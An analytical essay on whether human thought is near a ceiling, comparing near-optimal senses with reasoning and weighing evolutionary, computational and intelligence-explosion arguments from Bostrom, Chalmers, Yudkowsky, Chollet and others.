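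World-class chess seems possible on less power than a brain uses, at least for a device whose components switch far faster than neurons. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a performance rating of about 2,900. Such a phone uses a few watts.

The most capable general models probably use much more energy than a brain. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top score on a widely used index of AI ability. A brain uses about 0.015 kilowatt-hours in 45 minutes. We can't tell from the price how much electricity the model used, but if only 1 per cent of it paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the model used about 180 times as much energy as a brain.

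The machine's advantage in time varies more. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Center for AI Safety gave AI systems up to 24 hours for each project.

Machines also practise far more than people. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000. But professionals also learn from centuries of other people's games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

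The difference is much larger for language. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. People therefore seem to learn far more from each word than such models do, although this comparison leaves out how evolution has prepared the brain for language. A model that knows more than any person is not evidence that people could learn more from the same number of words.

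In Go, at least part of the machines' lead came from knowledge that people could acquire. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional players began to make better moves after programs overtook them. Human brains hadn't changed, so earlier professionals had not been at the limit of what people could do.

### Whether differences between people reveal a ceiling

If human thought were near a hard ceiling, the most able people might be crowded just below it. IQ scores can't show such crowding because they are based on ranks. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 97.7 per cent of the sample gets 130, whether that person solved slightly more problems than average or ten times as many.

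If everyone's reasoning improved by the same proportion, their ranks would stay the same, and so would their IQ scores once test makers had updated the scale. The highest possible score depends mainly on the number of people. Among 8 billion people, the top-ranked person would have an IQ of about 195, however well that person can think.

Researchers looking for a ceiling therefore need a measure with a true zero and equal units, such as the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. Most adults can repeat five to nine, so people near the top of this range repeat about 1.8 times as many as people near the bottom.

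Sensory thresholds vary more than that. Hecht's seven observers differed by a factor of up to 2.7 in the number of photons they needed to see a flash. Hearing thresholds in healthy young adults have a standard deviation of about 5 decibels at middle frequencies, so the middle 95 per cent of people span about 20 decibels, a factor of 10 in sound pressure or 100 in power. Some of this variation may arise because people differ in their willingness to report a faint signal, which changed the thresholds of Teich's men by a factor of four.

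A narrow spread between people is more likely to mean that they are built alike than that they are near a limit. Most men's heights are within about 10 per cent of the average, but we can't infer from this how tall an animal can be. If a narrow spread were a sign of a limit, memory for digits would seem closer to its limit than hearing.

The effect of practice is more informative. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours and raised the number he could recall from 7 to 79. A keen runner, he grouped the digits into running times and other familiar numbers. By contrast, practice seems to improve a healthy young person's hearing threshold by only a few decibels.

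Calculation speed shows a similarly wide range. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds. The method taught in schools requires 169 single-digit multiplications and would take most people several minutes even with a pencil. Some experts doubted that the test conditions were strict enough, but people who calculate much more slowly than Devi still far outperform ordinary adults.

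However, when Ericsson's student had to remember consonants instead of digits, his span was only about six. Practice had given him a much better method for digits but had apparently left his underlying short-term memory unchanged. That memory may well have a fixed capacity, but he still learned to remember more than ten times as many digits as before.

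## Explanations of why selection perfected some senses and not thought

The student who learned to recall 79 digits improved by finding a better method. A rod cell has much less room to improve, because it already registers nearly every photon that activates its pigment. There are four main explanations for such differences. Limits on thought may be harder to measure, the senses may have been easier for selection to improve, the drawbacks of extra thinking may soon outweigh its benefits, or the brain may receive too little information for better thinking to help. All four could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

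### Limits that nobody can measure

A photon count has a single scale and a known upper bound, since no detector can register more photons than arrive. Most thinking has no single scale or known bound, so thought could be at a limit without anyone noticing. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson observes in *Constraints on Sensory Processing* (2014) that researchers can see how nervous systems cope with constraints more clearly in the senses than elsewhere, because it is unusually obvious what a sense is for.

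If measurement explained the whole difference, the difference should disappear when researchers score both kinds of performance the same way. Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues made such a comparison possible with a pointing task. People had to touch a screen quickly, winning points for hitting one circle but losing points for hitting another that overlapped it. Nobody's hand is perfectly accurate, so choosing where to aim is mathematically equivalent to choosing between lotteries described in words. People seemed nearly optimal at pointing but far from optimal with lotteries.

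Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues argue in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?* (2014) that this contrast comes partly from different standards. Researchers who study pointing usually measure efficiency, while those who study lotteries usually test whether people break a rule of rational choice. In one pointing example, hitting the reward circle earns 100 points, hitting the penalty circle loses 100, and hitting the overlap earns nothing. With the accuracy of one real participant, the best aim would earn about 88 points per attempt. Ignoring the penalty and aiming at the centre of the reward circle would earn about 84, which is 95 per cent efficient. Someone who prefers lottery A to B, B to C and C to A has broken a rule of rational choice, even if the three lotteries differ in value by only a penny.

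The standard analysis in these studies compares each participant with an ideal pointer whose hand is just as unsteady, so it doesn't penalise clumsiness. In Jarvstad and colleagues' two experiments, people failed to make the best use of the time allowed, although the standard analysis might still have classed them as optimal. Small changes to the task, which would not have affected an ideal performer, changed whether people counted as optimal.

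Studies comparing gambles presented as numbers with gambles presented as targets to hit have had mixed results. The review *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* describes one study in which people took different risks with the two kinds of gamble, and another in which they did about equally well with both. *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions* reports that the same people, with both kinds of gamble, broke the rule that a feature shared by two options should not affect the choice between them.

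However, at least part of the difference is real. Herce Castañón and colleagues had people average the angles of striped patterns. Making the patterns fainter and varying their angles each reduced accuracy by about 12 per cent, but people allowed only for the faintness. In one experiment they could skip a trial and have a 75 per cent chance of being marked correct. They should have skipped equally often in both conditions, but they skipped less often when the angles varied. Different standards can't explain this, because the task and scoring were the same. But since people were equally accurate in both conditions, the result shows that they misjudge the reliability of their own thinking, not that thinking is further from its limit than seeing.

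Measurement also can't explain why doctors gave a probability of 95 per cent when the right answer was 2 per cent, or why a program on a phone can play chess at grandmaster level when most people can't, because both tasks have clear scales. The measurement explanation works best for open-ended thinking, but there it means only that nobody knows how far people are from a limit.

### The problem that selection had to solve

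Selection can improve a light-sensitive pigment one amino acid at a time, and what counts as an improvement hardly changes. False signals caused by heat interfered with vision in early fish as much as they do in cats. By contrast, whether better abstract reasoning leads to more offspring depends on the problems people meet, what their rivals can do and what their group already knows. On this account, old faculties with a fixed purpose should be close to their limits, and recent faculties with many uses should be further away.

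Some evidence fits the idea that selection perfected the abilities animals regularly needed. Animals often have to add up evidence over a few seconds, and in Brunton's click task both rats and people did this with no measurable noise in memory. Early humans never had to read a base rate as a percentage, and people do better when it is given as a number of people, which is closer to what someone could count in daily life.

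The time available also matters. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have more surviving offspring than other people by a fraction s. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. To spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, the mutation needs this ratio to grow 9,999-fold, which takes about

ln(9,999)/s ≈ 9.2/s generations

The Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg calculate in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) that a gene variant with a reproductive advantage of 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread through a human population. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years.

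If abstract thought is 100,000 years old, the upper end of Moravec's estimate, selection has had about 4,000 generations to improve it. A mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent would have spread from one person in 10,000 to about one in 185, while a mutation with an advantage of 1 per cent would have reached nearly everyone. The short time could explain why people lack many small improvements, but it can't easily explain why they lack a large one that a single mutation could have produced.

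An old sense isn't necessarily a good one, either. Bacteria followed chemicals long before any animal had rod cells, yet the chemical sensing of *E. coli* is still far below its physical limit. A more general problem is that old faculties with a fixed purpose are also the easiest to measure. They may therefore look closer to their limits than reasoning does either because selection perfected them or because researchers can tell how good they are.

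Three other factors may have slowed the improvement of thought:

- Selection in favour of a particular change is fairly weak for most traits in most species, according to reviews that Bostrom and Sandberg cite.
- Inherited design restricts what selection can change, since Wilson reports that across 131 species of mammal the main parts of the brain, apart from the smell centre, grow together in a regular pattern.
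- Human brains grew quickly by evolutionary standards, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that selection for heavier brains was very weak in each generation, which they take as a sign that the costs of a larger brain held it back.

### Where extra thinking stops paying

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't already smarter, if seemingly simple chemical changes in the brain can improve memory. They answered that mental abilities have drawbacks, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* explains for general readers. Selection stops improving an ability when the harm from a further gain would outweigh the benefit.

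Some of the costs arise within a single task. Suppose that a task yields 1 − e^(−0.6t) units of reward after t seconds, so that most of the reward comes early, and that switching to another task takes 5 seconds. The average reward per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest, at 0.104, for a person who switches after 2.9 seconds. It falls to 0.075 for someone who switches after 1 second and 0.067 for someone who switches after 10. A drug that lengthened attention would therefore help people who switch too early and harm people who already switch at the best time. The best time also depends on the setting, and would be 4.6 seconds if switching took 20 seconds.

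Studies of stimulants show a similar pattern. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQ scores. In another, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers do worse. These results suggest that some people's brain chemistry is near a local optimum, but they don't show what a differently built brain could do.

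Improving one mental ability can also weaken another or create problems for the body. A baby with a larger head is harder to deliver, and a mother with a wider pelvis would walk less efficiently. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no distinct limits, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory that keeps everything makes it harder to pick out what matters. They also cite findings that people with a large working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore.

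This evidence is uneven. Shereshevskii was one unusual man, and missing one's name in a laboratory task is a small drawback of a better memory. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which seems to contradict the idea that strengthening one ability weakens another. But such trade-offs could exist without showing up in these comparisons, just as people with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same money on both.

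A simple calculation shows why a cost can stop selection long before physics does. Suppose that an animal gains a benefit of b ln x from an amount x of mental processing, and that the processing costs cx in energy and time. Each doubling of x adds the same benefit, b ln 2, but costs twice as much as the doubling before it. The net benefit, b ln x − cx, is greatest where its slope, b/x − c, is zero. Selection therefore stops at

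x = b/c

With b = 10 and c = 0.1, it stops at 100 units:

| Amount of processing | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.1 | 5 | 34.1 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 200 | 53.0 | 20 | 33.0 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 100 | −30.9 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the laws of physics. Selection would stop at 100 units of processing whether physics allowed a brain to do 1,000 or a billion. If food became easier to find, so that fueling each unit took half as much effort, selection would stop at 200.

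The resources that thought requires can't be the whole explanation, because senses require a lot of them too. Wilson describes fast-flying flies with light receptors that respond quickly, and slow-flying flies with slower receptors that use less energy. The calculation suggests why some senses still reach a physical limit. Selection reaches such a limit only if the limit is below b/c. A rod can't respond to more photons than its pigment absorbs. If responding to nearly all of them is worth the resources required, selection can bring the rod to that limit. Reasoning has no known physical limit that low, so the resources it requires may stop selection before it reaches one.

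This is probably the best single account of the difference, because it explains both why some senses reach a limit and why others, such as *E. coli*'s, don't. But nobody has measured b or c for human thought, or shown that the benefits of thinking grow logarithmically. Without those measurements, someone could explain any level of performance by choosing suitable values for b and c.

Hills concludes that a "supermind" that is better at everything is unlikely ever to exist. His argument suggests that a drug is unlikely to produce one in a human brain, but it applies much less to minds that have a different energy supply and whose size at birth is not limited by the mother's pelvis.

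### Limits on the information that reaches the brain

Better processing helps an animal only as far as its senses and the world supply information it can use. If a lack of information limited thought, people should use nearly all the information they receive and do better mainly when they receive more.

The fly's neuron H1 fits this description because it makes nearly the best use of the information its receptors supply. Forecasters may fit it too, if market prices already reflect most of what anyone could know. But people often lose information after their senses have taken it in, as in Yeon and Rahnev's experiments. The question gave the doctors all the information they needed, and a mathematician who knows the axioms also has all the information needed.

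Poor information could still have influenced how brains evolved. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), modelled an animal, such as a jellyfish, that must decide whether to flee from a possible predator. The animal can evolve a better sensor, which uses more energy, and a different threshold, the strength of signal that makes it flee.

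An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose that a predator is present half the time, that failing to flee from it costs 3 units and that fleeing for no reason costs 1. A poor sensor gives signals that are stronger on average when a predator is present, by one standard deviation of the noise. The last column gives the average cost over two occasions, one with a predator and one without, and leaves out the cost of the sensor:

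| Animal | Predators missed | Needless escapes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flees | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poor sensor, neutral threshold | 31% | 31% | 1.23 |
| Poor sensor, low threshold | 5% | 73% | 0.89 |
| Sensor 50% better, neutral threshold | 23% | 23% | 0.91 |

With a neutral threshold, the poor sensor is worse than no sensor. Lowering the threshold makes the sensor worth having, and helps slightly more than improving the sensor by half. Turner and colleagues conclude that animals could begin to use information only if their processing made up for unreliable sensors. So bad input can make good processing more valuable.

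The model also supports the idea that selection had an easier problem with the senses. A better sensor reduces both kinds of error, so it helps wherever the decision matters enough to justify the resources the sensor uses. Lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how common and dangerous predators are.

Sensors in the model have diminishing returns as well. Suppose that missing every predator would lower an animal's lifetime fitness by 10 units, that fleeing on every safe occasion would lower it by another 10, and that each unit of sensor quality lowers it by 0.25. By Turner and colleagues' equations, selection stops improving the sensor when the signal is 4.7 standard deviations above the noise. Making both errors ten times as harmful raises this limit only to 6.4. Real animals do use a lot of energy on their sensors, and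 Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that a blowfly's retina uses 8 per cent of the insect's energy.

Another result complicates comparisons with an ideal observer. When predators are very dangerous, the model animal evolves a good sensor but still flees at weak signals, so it partly disregards reliable information. An experimenter who counted only correct answers would call this inefficient, even though it is the best policy for survival. Something similar may explain why people seem to waste some information, but only in tasks where one kind of mistake used to be much worse than the other.

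The model explains little about reasoning itself, because it treats processing as a single threshold that takes no time or energy to apply. Planning a hunt or following an argument takes many steps, each of which uses both.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turned questions like these into a test for proposals to improve people with drugs, genes or implants. Under their "evolutionary optimality challenge", anyone who proposes a change has to explain why, if it would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. Someone who can't explain this should suspect a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the test and gives three kinds of explanation for how an improvement could still be possible.

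The best trade-off may have changed since humans evolved. Concentrating on one thing for hours might have kept a hunter-gatherer from noticing a predator, but it helps an office worker get more done. Drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) can lengthen attention but reduce awareness of the surroundings, which may now be a good trade for the office worker. Food is also more plentiful, so a brain that used more energy would be less of a burden than it would have been then.

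Evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. Cells can't build silicon chips, so the lack of a natural memory chip is no reason to think that an implanted one would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues add that this reasoning holds only if evolution couldn't have achieved the same result by other means. That makes it less convincing for memory, because neurons already store a great deal, and we would still have to explain why they didn't evolve to store text exactly. Selection may also have got stuck at a local optimum, or a useful mutation may not have had time to spread.

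People may also want a trait that selection did not favour, such as a better long-term memory, even if it did nothing for survival or reproduction. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues advise looking for the disadvantage that kept the trait from evolving and deciding whether that disadvantage is acceptable. Mice that scientists engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. A wild mouse might be worse off with both changes, and a person might not want a better memory if it came with greater sensitivity to pain.

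The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the challenge assumes evolved traits are optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that its purpose is to find the ways in which they aren't, and that anyone who overrates evolution will merely be too cautious. This is a reasonable defence of the challenge as a guide to choosing drugs, but the challenge is less useful as a guide to the limits of thought, where too much caution would mean mistaking an ordinary drawback for a ceiling. Even if none of the three answers applied to some mental ability, the most likely conclusion would be that improving it has a hidden drawback, not that improving it is physically impossible.

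## What the contrast implies about a ceiling on intelligence

A drawback that stopped selection from improving the human brain need not affect a mind with a different body or energy supply. How much better such a mind could be, and what it would take to build one, are further questions. Writers on the subject draw conclusions of very different strength:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
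| There is no evidence of a hard ceiling at the human level | A search that has found no sign of one |
| There is probably large room above the human level | Good reason to think a ceiling would have shown itself, or much better performance on many kinds of task |
| That room is cheap to reach | Measurements of how fast the cost rises as performance improves |

The contrast between the senses and thought mainly supports the weakest of these. Researchers have measured losses in perception, judgement and games, and none of their findings shows that the human level is a hard ceiling for thought in general. But they would also have missed a ceiling if they didn't know how to recognise one.

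### From no sign of a limit to no limit

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that people are at a hard ceiling. If a ceiling would usually show itself, the chance of finding no sign might be 0.1 with a ceiling and 0.9 without one. Once the search has found nothing, the chance of a ceiling is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.027

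or about 3 per cent. If a ceiling would mostly stay hidden, so that the chance of finding no sign is 0.8 with a ceiling and 0.9 without one, the same search lowers the 20 per cent only to about 18. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should end up at 11 per cent.

How easily a ceiling could be detected depends on the task. Researchers can calculate the best possible score in draughts, or in judging which deck some cards came from, so a ceiling would be easy to see. They can't do this for open-ended thinking, where a ceiling could easily stay hidden. Bacterial navigation gives another reason for caution, because specialists wrongly thought for almost fifty years that they saw a limit there.

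Finding something that outperforms people is much stronger evidence against a ceiling than finding no sign of one. Chess programs play better than people, so people cannot be at a ceiling in chess that applies to devices of any material. But the programs barely change the chance that people are at the ceiling for brains made of neurons.

### The case for large room

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) sees little reason to think that human thought is close to the limits set by physics and computation, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper bound. This is a reason to start with a low probability that human thought is near a ceiling, but it isn't decisive. If evolution had been pushing intelligence upwards until it met a ceiling, it would be no coincidence to find people there.

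It therefore matters whether intelligence was still improving when human evolution reached its present stage. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence in the size of the brain, which uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would then shrink the brain and keep the amount of thinking the same. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees' while human methods of thinking were presumably improving. Yudkowsky infers that better methods made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that extra thinking remained beneficial for most of human evolution.

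The argument is sound, but it covers only the rise of intelligence to the human level, not levels above it. Yudkowsky also points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and that the benefits of further brain growth may have levelled off recently. A ceiling on intelligence could explain this levelling off, but so could difficult births or a shortage of food.

His more direct evidence is what he calls "visible headroom". Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains contain about a hundred trillion synapses. He suspects the brain's methods are at least as far from the best possible as its neurons are from the physical limits of hardware. He admits that this impression comes from long acquaintance with psychology and that no single study establishes it. Arithmetic is also an example that favors his argument, since human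 ancestors never needed to multiply large numbers. But it does show that a brain can have enormous computing resources and still be unable to apply them to a simple problem.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the hardware of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. If a signal has to cross a mind and return within 10 milliseconds, a mind made of nerve fibres can be at most 60 centimetres wide, while one that uses light can be up to 1,500 kilometres wide.

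The most secure part of the case is that a mind could be faster than ours, because this doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. A mind that worked like a human one but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. However, a fast mind with poor methods might only reach the wrong answer sooner, and Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

Bostrom also suggests that people may be the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since the first species capable of it would have done so. Even if he is right that people are close to the minimum intelligence needed, the ceiling could be just above it.

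The room above human level may also vary between abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence, because outstanding performance on one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability. On that view, there may be vast room above people in arithmetic, very little in some other skill, and no single ceiling for all abilities. Machines' results fit this view, since they are superhuman in chess but below professional standard in much office work.

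### Chollet's case for a limit near the human level

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, has given two reasons to doubt that there is much room above human intelligence. One comes from his definition of intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the website of a reasoning test he designed, summarizes it as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it doesn't know. This definition doesn't include speed or memory.

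An efficiency has a maximum. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and says that beyond some point any improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to that point. Chollet also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are born knowing very little but able to learn very efficiently.

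Some of the measurements fit this picture. People use more than half of the information in Drugowitsch's cards, and children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. But the comparison with language models shows only that people need less data than particular machines. Measuring how close people are to the best possible learner requires knowing how well that learner would do. Towell names Solomonoff induction as the ideal, a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so nobody has calculated how close people come to it.

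Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples but argues that they can think about the relations between only about seven variables at a time. A notebook can store 500 variables, but people may still miss patterns that involve hundreds of them at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, something biologists had been unable to do reliably for decades. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures, so Chollet could reply that it was not an efficient learner. But if a mind with plenty of data can solve problems that people can't, efficient learning is only part of what makes a mind capable.

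Chollet's other reason comes from his 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which intelligent machines design better ones, is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet argues that a mind can't become much more intelligent in isolation, because its abilities also depend on its body, upbringing and culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power over the world. He says most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, and concludes that the environment puts a "hard limit" on any individual's intelligence.

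*Limits to Learning*, a forum post drawing on research into cultural evolution, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines.

MIRI replies that the environment limited chimpanzees too, yet humans became far more capable on the same planet. The abilities of the cleverest people are also a poor guide to what other minds could do, because all human brains share one basic design. If a new ability needed ten genes and each was present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so selection could hardly favour it. Nearly all human children have had other people around them, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop without them. Children who grow up alone therefore don't show that such brains couldn't have evolved.

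These replies are convincing against a hard limit at the human level, but less so against the claim that the world slows a better mind down. MIRI partly concedes that claim. It imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can't run new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50.

That guess can be turned into an assumption about the work. If a fraction w of a project can't be accelerated and the rest becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by

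1 / (w + (1 − w)/1,000)

A factor of 50 requires w, the share of their time that the researchers spend waiting for the outside world, to be about 2 per cent. If w were 10 per cent, the factor would be about 10, and if it were 50 per cent, the factor would be 2. Much of the disagreement between Chollet and MIRI is therefore about w, which probably differs greatly between mathematics and medicine.

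A machine doesn't have to be isolated, either. In *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?*, Oberbrunner (2026) accepts that minds develop together with their surroundings, but points out that AI systems already work through the internet and in automated laboratories. Chollet therefore describes what a more intelligent machine would need, but doesn't show that the machine couldn't get it.

### Limits that come from the problem

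Some problems would be unsolvable for any mind. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast is useless once the error is 100 times its original size, which takes about 13 days. Instruments 100 times as precise would add only another 13 days, and a perfect reasoner with the old instruments could forecast no further than a correct model of the atmosphere allows. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow so much faster than errors in large weather systems that forecasts may have a time limit, however precise the instruments.

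Such a limit applies equally to people and machines, so extra intelligence helps less with that task. But a better mind can still choose a better task. Nobody can say long in advance which way a broomstick balanced on someone's palm will lean, but a person can keep it upright with small corrections. Likewise, a forecaster who can't predict rain on a given day next year can still predict the average rainfall for that month.

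Other problems are hard because they require too much computation. The best-known example has a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule or to show that none exists. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each further switch doubles the number. 许 (2026) explains in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form.

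If trying every setting were the only method, speed would help very little. A machine 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more switches in the same time. Yudkowsky describes a similar scenario, the "intelligence fizzle", in which most interesting problems are so hard that exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially larger brains.

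In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method could avoid exponential growth in the hardest cases of the switch problem. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a method whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). If that formula held exactly, the number of steps for a problem with a million switches would have about 117,000 digits, compared with 301,000 digits for trying every setting, and both are far too many steps to carry out in practice.

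The actual method is even less practical. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. So no real problem became easier, even though a barrier that researchers had relied on for 27 years turned out not to exist.

The episode is mainly a reason to be cautious about unproved barriers. Researchers believed the hypothesis largely because nobody had found a way around it, and the argument about human intelligence has to avoid inferring a firm limit from a failed search in the same way. The model's first version of the proof was unreadable, according to Impagliazzo, who helped rewrite it so that people could follow it. People may therefore be able to understand a result that they were unable to find.

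The larger question of P versus NP, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, remains open. If the answer were yes and the method were practical, finding a mathematical proof of reasonable length would be about as easy as checking one, and there would be immense room to surpass human mathematicians. If the answer is no, as most computer scientists have long believed, some problems will remain hard for every mind. A yes would have contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting the hypothesis removed one obstacle to a yes, but either answer is still possible.

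Other barriers have been proved. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size requires time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. But such results are about finding exact answers in the hardest cases. Chess programs play far better than people without playing perfectly, so we can infer little about how much improvement is possible from a proof that perfection is out of reach.

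### How much an improvement near a limit is worth

The senses suggest another reason for modest expectations, which is that a faculty near its limit has little left to gain. Suppose an animal picks the brighter of two patches correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that its signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of the number of photons it uses. What it would gain from an ideal sensor depends on its present efficiency:

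| Present efficiency, by photons | Correct choices with an ideal sensor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 96.5% |
| 10% | more than 99.9% |

An animal that already uses 80 per cent of the photons would gain little from an ideal sensor. *E. coli*, which is far from its limit, might climb a chemical gradient up to ten times as fast with one.

An example in MIRI's reply shows how the same could hold for thought. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this guesses heads every time and is right on about 146 of 200 tosses. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

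(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This person will be right about 145 times by always guessing the likelier side. Someone who knows everything about the coin gets about one more guess right than a good learner does, because the learner soon finds out nearly everything there is to know.

But if the sequence repeats head, tail, tail, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. Its user guesses tails nearly every time and is right on about 133 of 200 tosses, while someone who notices the pattern is right almost every time. Although the rule is nearly perfect for another kind of sequence, it does poorly on this one, and its user would have no way of knowing that better predictions were possible.

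Whether human thought has much to gain therefore depends largely on how many useful patterns people can't notice. Yudkowsky discusses one argument that there are few, which is that people can already represent ideas as abstract as linear algebra, so they may have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything. He replies that being able to follow any calculation doesn't give someone a mind suited to the subject. A person with endless paper and patience could carry out by hand every step of a program that understands linear algebra, and still not understand it. He also concedes that people seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. That is weak evidence, though, because they would have trouble imagining technologies they couldn't understand.

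Small improvements can also matter more in thought than in a single act of perception, because reasoning often has many steps that must all be right. As in chess endings, a mind could be close to the ceiling on every step and still have a lot to gain on long problems. Checking can reduce this effect by catching mistakes before they spread.

### Whether the room is cheap to reach

People who expect rapid progress must assume both that there is room above the human level and that each improvement makes the next one feasible. Chalmers calls the central assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers, provided that intelligence has a scale on which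 "100 times" is meaningful. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, 5, 2.5 and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, even if the ceiling is far higher.

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that large gains in ability didn't need huge amounts of extra hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But evolution took millions of years to improve the brain's methods, and that may have been the harder part.

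Engineers can copy a better design at once, while natural selection needs many generations to spread it. They can also plan a whole wheel in advance, whereas evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating one because a partly formed wheel is no use. Chalmers suggests that designers of minds could similarly skip the useless intermediate stages that trap evolution at a local optimum. This is a good reason to think that artificial minds could reach designs that evolution couldn't, but it doesn't show that reaching them would be easy, since the designers would have to know which designs to aim for.

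Chip design already provides a less dramatic example of self-improvement. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers that help design the next ones. This loop has brought continued growth but no explosion, though it included large teams of people and new factories, which both take time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop without new factories, in which AI systems improve their own software while hardware stays fixed. That loop would speed up if the systems got better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find, and would die out otherwise.

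The sensory cases can't help settle this. Rod cells near their physical limit show that selection can reach such a limit through a long series of small improvements, if each one increases fitness. But we can't use them to estimate what the next improvement to a mind would require.
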